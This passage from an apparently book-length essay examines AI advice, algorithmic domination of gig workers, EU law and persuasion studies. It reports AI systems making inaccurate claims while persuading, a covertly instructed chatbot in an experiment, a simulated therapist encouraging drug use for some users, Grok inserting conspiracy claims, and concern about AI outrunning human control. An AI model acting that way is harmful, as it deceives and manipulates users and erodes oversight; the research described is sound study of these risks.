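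People have long relied on shared sources and benefited from it. Millions of people plan their day around the same few weather forecasts. Their expectations about rain are less independent than if they each studied the sky, but they are much more accurate, which is worth the loss of diversity. Residents can likewise benefit from consulting the same chatbot about locks if it knows more about them than they do. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) describes the trade-off between getting advice early, which can supply knowledge that a person lacks, and first committing to a judgement privately, which can preserve information that the advice would have displaced.

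This reply is right about the weather, but forecasts have advantages that much AI advice lacks. Forecasters take their measurements from satellites and weather stations, so forecasts don't get worse when the public stops watching the clouds. A chatbot that recommends locks may depend on reviews by people who tested them, and fewer people will write reviews if everyone asks the chatbot. A wrong forecast is also obvious by the next day, while a bad lock can go unnoticed for years and bad advice about how to vote may never come to light. Finally, a forecast leaves people to decide what to do about the rain, whereas a chatbot that tells them which candidate to support or how to end a story makes much more of the decision for them.

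People in a herd often don't deserve blame, even when herding does harm. Carla deprived everyone after her of what her research had found, but she was entitled to buy the lock that seemed safer. It is more reasonable to blame whoever could easily have preserved that information. A review site can ask customers for their own rating before it shows them the average, and a chatbot can name a second option and explain what would make it the better choice. A company herds people unjustifiably if it knows its product is pushing them towards the same mistake and doesn't try remedies as easy as these, even if everything it tells them is true.

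## Subordination: living under the decisions of a machine

A courier can be subordinate to the delivery app she works for even during a week without a threat, a lie or a bad shift, because subordination is an ongoing relationship rather than a single act.

### The kind master

Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around relations of this sort. In *Republicanism* (1997), he wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the weaker party's interests. Pettit later preferred "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", because power need not dominate people who share control of it.

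Pettit's best-known case is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him choose his own work and hours. Pettit finds it absurd that defining freedom as simply the absence of interference would make this slave about as free as his neighbours. The slave does as he likes only because his master allows it, and the master could change his mind at any time. Knowing this, the slave watches his master's moods and keeps his opinions to himself. A record of how well his days went would not show this dependence, which is what is wrong with his position.

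Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think probability explains the case. Most masters might interfere, and even a kind one would probably punish insolence, so the slave has fewer real options than he seems to have. They think that if the master were certain never to interfere, he would not make the slave any less free. Pettit replies that the slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master until interference became less likely, which is a strange way to gain freedom.

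Niko Kolodny has a different objection, which is that people everywhere have the mere capacity to interfere with others. Your neighbours, for example, could band together tonight and overpower you. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people's real objection is to inferiority, standing below another person in a lasting hierarchy of power, authority or esteem. A hierarchy is less objectionable if people can easily leave it, or if the superior holds a limited office and has to answer to the people below.

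Kolodny's account better explains why subordination comes in degrees. If three other apps in the courier's town offer decent terms, her position is hardly comparable to a slave's. It is much worse if there is only one app, or if switching would mean losing the rating she spent four years earning.

### Whether a machine can dominate anyone

Pettit says a dominator must be an agent, either a person or a group, and can't be a mere system. On this view, the company dominates the courier and uses the software as its instrument. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave an older reason for exempting things in *Emile* (1762), where he argued that dependence on things does no harm to freedom, while dependence on other people corrupts everyone involved. A courier who loses a day's pay to snow is poorer, but the loss doesn't make her anyone's inferior. Kolodny would agree, since the inferiority he describes is always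 to another human being.

The opposing argument can start from Pettit's own account of agency. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List describe a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. It registers how things are, has a goal and acts on it, so they count it as a simple agent, though not as a person. Dispatch software also has a goal, such as short delivery times, tracks couriers and acts on what it finds. If a dominator only has to be an agent in this sense, the software would dominate a courier whenever it had power over her that nobody controlled.

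At present somebody usually controls the system. The company can change the target, restore her account or switch the system off, so the power is the company's, even if no manager ever looks at her case. Sometimes neither the company nor the firm that sold it the software can explain why her score fell. That is a further problem for her, but the company still dominates her. A machine would dominate people in its own right only if its owners could no longer overrule it.

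### Work assigned, scored and ended by software

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

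The word "solely" gives companies a reason to have a clerk approve whatever the software proposes, but courts have resisted this. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud, because Uber had not shown that its staff had played more than a symbolic part in the decisions. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

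The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), goes further for people who find work through apps. Its rules on management by software protect the self-employed as well as employees:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
- The platform must tell workers which main factors its software uses, how much each one counts, and how their own behaviour affects the results.
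- Workers can get an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, from a contact person with the authority to discuss it.
- The staff who oversee the software must have the power to override it, and the platform may not punish them for using that power.
- Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them to another platform.

The directive also bans platforms from using these systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. An app could not lawfully estimate how anxious a courier is before offering her a shift, though it could still show the worst shifts at midnight, because that requires no data about her emotional state. According to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), workers can also ask for a review of a decision, and a platform that has infringed their rights must correct the decision within two weeks or, if it can't,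 pay compensation.

Requiring a human to make the decision protects couriers less than it seems to. A manager who closes accounts on a whim dominates couriers just as software can, and on Kolodny's view a human superior may be worse. The duties to give reasons and to review decisions protect a courier more, because they let her challenge the power over her. But the platform conducts the review itself, so she may still need a union or a court. The option to move her ratings also makes it easier for her to leave.

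Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and 23 of the 27 missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted only three, without Lithuania. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive (Haász, 2026). On deadline day, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

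The delay matters because a directive generally imposes no duties on private companies until national law does. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and for now most of them must rely on the GDPR and their own country's existing protections. Even a good national law may not protect couriers who work for a subcontractor, since the subcontractor may have no control over the app. The directive requires states to give these couriers equal protection. Germany's upper house has suggested going further and making platforms employ food couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support this idea in *Employees without Employers*.

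In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. National governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The final text depends on negotiations between the EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

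### People who hand over their own judgement

A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband does so voluntarily. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which people give up such decisions. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time.

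A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from none to severe for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". It also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted following the chatbot's advice.

| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
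|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe forms, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

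A few users made themselves the chatbot's subordinates, calling it "Master" and asking its permission for everyday decisions. Others asked it whether to shower or eat first. Some sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that deferring helped her.

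Training on approval could make this worse, but the result of another of the study's tests was less worrying. A model that scores replies during training chose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the replies in general.

The percentages are rough. The rating model came within one level of human raters over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that close could still rate a moderate case as severe. Among conversations that people had rated, the rate of disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because different people were leaving ratings. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a user had obeyed the AI on one bad evening or for a year, and only sustained obedience resembles an ongoing relation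 of subordination.

Their definition also leaves out domination, which is Pettit's main concern. It counts people as disempowered if their beliefs are false, or if their judgements or actions don't fit their values. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. By the same definition, the kind master's slave could be empowered too, if he understands his position and lives by his own values as far as he can.

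### Deferring to a better judge

Deference can also help people live as they want to. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz argued that authority is justified when it serves the people under it, a view known as the service conception. Authority over a person is normally legitimate if following its directives would help him act on the reasons that already apply to him better than weighing those reasons himself would. The directive then replaces his own weighing instead of becoming one more reason to weigh.

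Suppose a man with diabetes has to decide each day whether to change his insulin dose. He gets this right 70% of the time and a program gets it right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of two things has happened:

- the program is right and he is wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- he is right and the program is wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

When they disagree, the program is right about 79% of the time (0.27 ÷ 0.34). Unless he can tell which cases are the exceptions, he does best to follow it every time, even when he feels sure it is wrong. He wants to stay healthy, and deferring helps him do so more often and leaves him more time for everything else.

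Raz also held that directives should be based on reasons that apply to the person who receives them. The insulin program meets this condition, but a delivery app that sends a courier wherever it suits the company does not. In later work, he added that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. Choosing whom to live with is surely one of these matters, and Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for disempowerment in the area of relationships.

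Three objections remain even when the adviser is good. One is that its advice can be hard to contest. The man can check the insulin program against his blood sugar within hours, but a woman has no comparable way to check whether a chatbot was right to call her boyfriend "toxic". People do trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, but they can ask for a second opinion, and professional bodies and courts restrain doctors in ways that no one yet restrains chatbots.

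Another is loss of skill. If the man stops thinking about his doses, his own judgement may decline until it is no better than a coin toss. The program will then be right in 90% of their disagreements, so he will have more reason to defer because deferring has made his judgement worse. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill needn't disempower anyone, as when sailors give up navigating by the stars for GPS. That seems right as long as people keep enough skill to notice when the machine has failed, for instance by checking the GPS against the coastline before the ship runs aground.

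The hardest objection to answer concerns the ability to leave. A very clever master might run a slave's life better than the slave could, and so pass Raz's main test, but the slave would still not be free. The test is good at showing when it is wise to follow someone, but giving them power that one can't take back needs further justification. A user can leave a chatbot by closing a window, but this is harder for someone who has come to depend on it emotionally or has nobody else to ask. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, users' other sources of support had collapsed.

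### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued over whether whole societies should defer to AI that is far more capable than people. People familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic told Axios that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Their reasoning resembles Raz's. Once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease, they argue, refusing to give it authority would be irrational, or even unethical.

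Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI. She noted that he also spoke of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

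Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. Castro quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free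 will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic, while Castro writes that he cited essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight. Both can be true if he cited the statements that supported him and did not address the ones Mills had quoted. Her sources on employees' views are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how widespread those views are.

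Amodei, Wang and Altman have all publicly rejected handing society over to AI, and Amodei's comparison with autocracy is close to Pettit's point about the kind master. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for work on cancer drugs, but it is less clear when the work consists of making decisions about people. Software can complete the whole task of assigning a night's deliveries, and by doing so it governs a thousand couriers. Whether the couriers can get reasons, overturn a decision or leave matters more than whether the work is called a task.

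Amodei also warned against letting AI build successive generations of AI with too little supervision, because their capabilities could advance faster than people can control. A company might then no longer be able to overrule its own system, and the courier's manager would be subject to the system's decisions much as the courier is.

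## Whether AI makes these harms larger or more intense

AI can increase the total harm from deception, manipulation and related practices by reaching more people (scale) or by affecting each person more strongly (intensity). For example, a persuader who changes the minds of 5% of 1,000 people changes 50 minds, while a system that changes the minds of 0.5% of 100 million people changes 500,000.

An AI system can manipulate more people than a human persuader without causing more total harm. If the persuader's 50 victims each lose €20,000, and the system's 500,000 victims each pay €2 too much for a kettle, the total loss is €1 million in both cases. Most of us would still think it worse to ruin fifty people, so how the harm is spread matters as well as how much there is.

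AI's low cost makes these harms larger, because a fraudster or a campaign can afford to approach more people. Personalisation should make them more intense, if an argument chosen for one person moves her more than one written for everybody. Persistence should also make them more intense, since a companion app can try to persuade the same user every evening for a year. Speed can make them both larger and more intense, because software can hold thousands of conversations at once and fit more arguments into each.

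### The amplification argument

A common argument for treating AI as a special danger runs like this:

1. A wrong is as bad for its victim whether a person or a machine commits it.
2. AI makes the wrong cheaper to repeat.
3. People's defences do not become cheaper at the same rate.
4. The total harm therefore grows.

AI can increase the number of victims even if it is no better than people at wronging someone. Suppose a fraudster takes €500 from each victim, and each conversation costs him €2 in wages. He profits only if he fools more than one person in 250. If a chatbot cuts the cost to 2 cents, he profits if he fools more than one in 25,000. He can now afford to try almost everyone, so the number of victims rises even though the average attempt is less likely to work.

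The wrong is almost certainly just as bad for the victim whether a person or an AI commits it. A pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice is no better off than one who loses them to a human impersonator. Somebody usually decided to run the software, which weakens a possible Kantian argument that the machine-generated lie is less insulting because nobody considered her and decided to use her.

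The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that the cost of the work AI now does held wrongdoers back. That is plausible for the fraudster, but a political campaign has a different problem, because most voters aren't listening. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. In their survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. After adding the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. That saving is useful but far smaller than a fall from €2 to 2 cents, and ordinary methods were much easier to expand.

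### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message by the same model did.

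Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older version of GPT-4o. This matters for the scale of harm because people can run models of this size on their own computers, where no AI company can stop them.

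The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than the plain one. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with an additional shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions. But the falsehoods did not seem to help, because one model that the researchers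 told to make things up made more false claims without persuading more people. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, so these chatbots may have misled people without deceiving them in the strict sense.

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025) put the larger figure at about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, called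 the shift "not a huge effect" in Scientific American. Here too the chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

If AI makes these harms more intense, it should affect people more than a human persuader would. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, but the results depended heavily on the model, the subject and whether there was a conversation.

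*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid for successful persuasion. Participants answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude or a human persuader. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

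| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude did more good than the humans when it was truthful and about twice as much harm when it wasn't. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no overall advantage over humans, although the model was somewhat better at misleading people.

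Newer models have out-persuaded much more skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

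The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI had been writing 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. So the models had won mainly by saying more, and did not seem to have found a method of persuasion that the champions had missed.

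The same team also tested whether people would donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the professionals raised it by 7 pence. However, the professionals were typing to strangers, and a friend or a fundraiser at the door might do better.

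### The small role of personalisation

There is surprisingly weak evidence that AI's arguments become more persuasive when it learns what each person is vulnerable to, as many people fear it will. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as a person's initial opinion, reasons for it, age and politics. They also trained some models on such data. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

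The best-known contrary result comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it.

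That last comparison was miscalculated. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). They estimate that personal information raised the odds by 49%, with a range from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The experiment is therefore compatible with either no benefit from personalisation or a large one, and the much bigger 2025 experiments are the better guide.

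All these studies used profiles with fairly little personal detail. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year might have a larger effect. Personal details can also help a system choose whom to manipulate, as well as how to phrase an argument. For example, the simulated therapist learned to encourage drug use in only 2% of users, an effect that would hardly show up in an average across all users.

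### Winning attention outside an experiment

Sceptics point out that these experiments pay people to sit through an argument, whereas real persuaders must first get them to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this objection in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

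Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one open conversation. The secretly instructed AI mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. Four in ten people in that group never saw the subject mentioned. The estimated effect on those who did was still only 0.068, so a passing remark in a chat about household budgets is evidently much less persuasive than ten minutes of argument.

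The hidden campaign also made users slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If a company pushed harder, more people would notice.

This is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, and it is a strong reason not to treat survey results as forecasts. It does not show that the total effect would be negligible. Velez and colleagues estimated that hidden persuasion changed the share of people who supported a monthly payment of $1,500 by one percentage point, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points. Among 100 million users, one point would be a million people. A campaign would need to get nearly five million people through the open conversation to match that. But the one-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero, participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers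 expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views.

Some people also bring the subject up themselves. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans asked chatbots about the 2026 midterm elections, and that some chatbots recommended candidates. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still receive 10,000 such requests daily, all from people who are already attentive.

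Chatbots have even better openings when people are shopping. In the e-book experiment, people had come to choose a book, so the chatbot that nearly tripled how often they chose sponsored titles never had to steer the conversation to books. The difficulty of finding an opening is therefore less of an obstacle to influencing what people buy than to changing their views on basic income.

### How quickly the effects fade

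Another reason for doubt is that people may soon return to their old opinions. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British experiments kept 36% to 42% of the change. For the American voters, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to the study's *Peer Review File*. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months after they had talked to an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

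The sceptics are right that changes in belief fade, but this matters less when someone needs to influence only one act. A campaign can talk to voters the week before the election, and a fraudster needs his victim to believe him only for an afternoon. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. To sign, people had to enter a name and an email address on a separate website. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the chatbots were mostly getting sympathisers to act.

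So far, repetition has not made up for the fading of persuasive effects. The weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no sign that the effects of hidden persuasion were building up. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. Most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people were learning to distrust it. Repetition seems more dangerous when the aim is to build a habit, as with a companion app, than when it is to win an argument.

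### When persuasion by facts is not manipulation

The sceptics' best point is that most of these studies measure persuasion, and that changing someone's mind with facts is usually not wrong. The evidence supports them, because factual arguments changed opinions more than psychological techniques did. In the field experiment, people could also see the influence that worked, and they rated the open conversation as far more likely to be an attempt at persuasion.

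However, the reply assumes that people can examine the facts they are given. In the contest with the debaters, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. Participants were also hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

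An honest adviser with a lot to say could also overwhelm people, so volume alone does not make a chatbot manipulative. Using volume is closer to manipulation when a company chooses it because people can't keep up. On Klenk's account, that company is careless, because it chose the method for its effect rather than to show people good reasons.

The reply is also weaker for actions than for opinions. In the petition experiments, instructing the AI to give information about the issue changed attitudes the most but produced the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A combined strategy, which could use emotion, the prospect of regret, and small commitments that led to larger ones, raised signing by 23.7 points. Some of this is ordinary encouragement, but people also use these methods in guilt trips and high-pressure selling.

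### Whether people can defend themselves

The quiz takers who grew warier of Claude show that people have some defences. After people had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they later went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop when a human had argued for the wrong answer. But the quiz gave people ten chances to judge the same adviser within minutes, and a fraud victim may get only one.

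Other individual defences look weak. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that teaching people about AI protects them. People who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as other people.

Collective defences take less effort than individual ones. Velez and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could detect a company's secret changes to a popular chatbot's instructions by sending it the same questions every week and comparing the answers. One audit protects every user, which makes public chatbots, at least, an exception to the premise that defence takes more effort than attack. Auditing does not help much against a fraudster with a private model, because no auditor sees his messages.

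### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Persuasion by AI can also do good. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory briefly discussed it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. A review that Velez and colleagues cite found an average reduction in such beliefs of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That is somewhat larger than the effect of open conversation on views about basic income in Velez and colleagues' own study.

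One could object that chatbots are equally able to spread conspiracy theories. Researchers have shown that they can persuade people to adopt such beliefs as well as to drop them. The quiz experiment gives a rough idea of how the gains and losses compare. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. If it argues for the right answer a fraction *q* of the time, the average change is

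12.2*q* − 15.1(1 − *q*)

which is positive when *q* is above about 55%. By this measure, an adviser that usually tells the truth leaves people better informed than they would be alone, even if it sometimes misleads them. The figure comes from questions with two possible answers, so it would be rash to apply it to medicine or politics.

People who already deceive others have no reason to make their chatbots truthful, and informing other people better does not help the pensioner who lost her savings. Correcting some people's false beliefs therefore does not excuse the wrongs done to others, but it does weaken the claim that cheaper persuasion must make things worse overall. The overall effect depends on who uses it, for what, and what people would have heard otherwise. A voter who would have watched misleading advertisements may be better informed by a chatbot that is right four times out of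 five.

### New harms, or more of the old ones

Most of the harms that AI multiplies existed before it. Fraudsters have long posed as relatives, landlords have threatened tenants, and salesmen have rushed nervous customers. If AI helps a fraudster deceive a thousand more people in the same way, that adds a thousand wrongs of a familiar kind.

Some harms appear only when AI influences many people. Fifty changed votes rarely decide a national election, but 500,000 might, and the resulting government would also rule many people who never used a chatbot. Correlated errors are similar, because a society can absorb scattered mistakes more easily than the same mistake everywhere.

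The best candidate for something new about AI is a company's control over private conversations. A newspaper owner can change the paper's editorial position, but rivals can read the paper. If a party told 100,000 canvassers to mislead voters, one of them would soon tell a journalist. A company could change what a chatbot tells millions of people while only a few employees knew, and each user would see only her own conversation. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, as Velez and colleagues recount. That change was obvious, but a company could more subtly refuse to argue for one side of a dispute, which would give it power even if everybody had equal access to its models.

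### The verdict on scale and on intensity

AI very probably makes these harms larger where human labour was the main cost, as in fraud, extortion and impersonation, though how much larger is unknown. Bengio and colleagues report documented cases of all three, but no reliable statistics on how often they happen and limited systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread. They cite a finding that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated, but that figure excludes AI-generated content that nobody flagged or recognised. The case is weaker in politics, because AI makes arguments easier to produce but doesn't make voters listen to them. That could change as people ask chatbots more of their questions. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns are already experimenting with AI that texts voters.

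Whether AI makes these harms more intense depends on whether the person is already engaged. Someone who stays in a written conversation with a current model will probably change her mind more than if she had talked to an expert, mainly because the model gives her more claims than she can check. Most of that change fades within months, personalisation has added little to it, and hidden persuasion in everyday use has barely moved people's political views. Bengio and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models are as good at convincing people of false claims as of true ones, and whether growing emotional dependence on chatbots will make chatbots more influential. The second question matters more for intensity because no large persuasion study has yet tested a chatbot that its users were already emotionally attached to.

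## The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation by AI

In June 2024, five years after an expert group in Brussels proposed its non-binding rule, the EU made part of that rule law by adopting the AI Act. Article 5 of the Act bans several uses of AI, and the first two bans concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use certain techniques to distort people's decisions. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only when the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so a company can manipulate its customers in less harmful ways without breaking either ban.

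### What changed from the 2021 proposal

The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only physical or psychological harm. That would have banned very little, because subliminal messages hardly work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm, and harm to groups. The final text also covers systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. The second ban originally protected people only on grounds of age and disability, and Parliament added social or economic situation.

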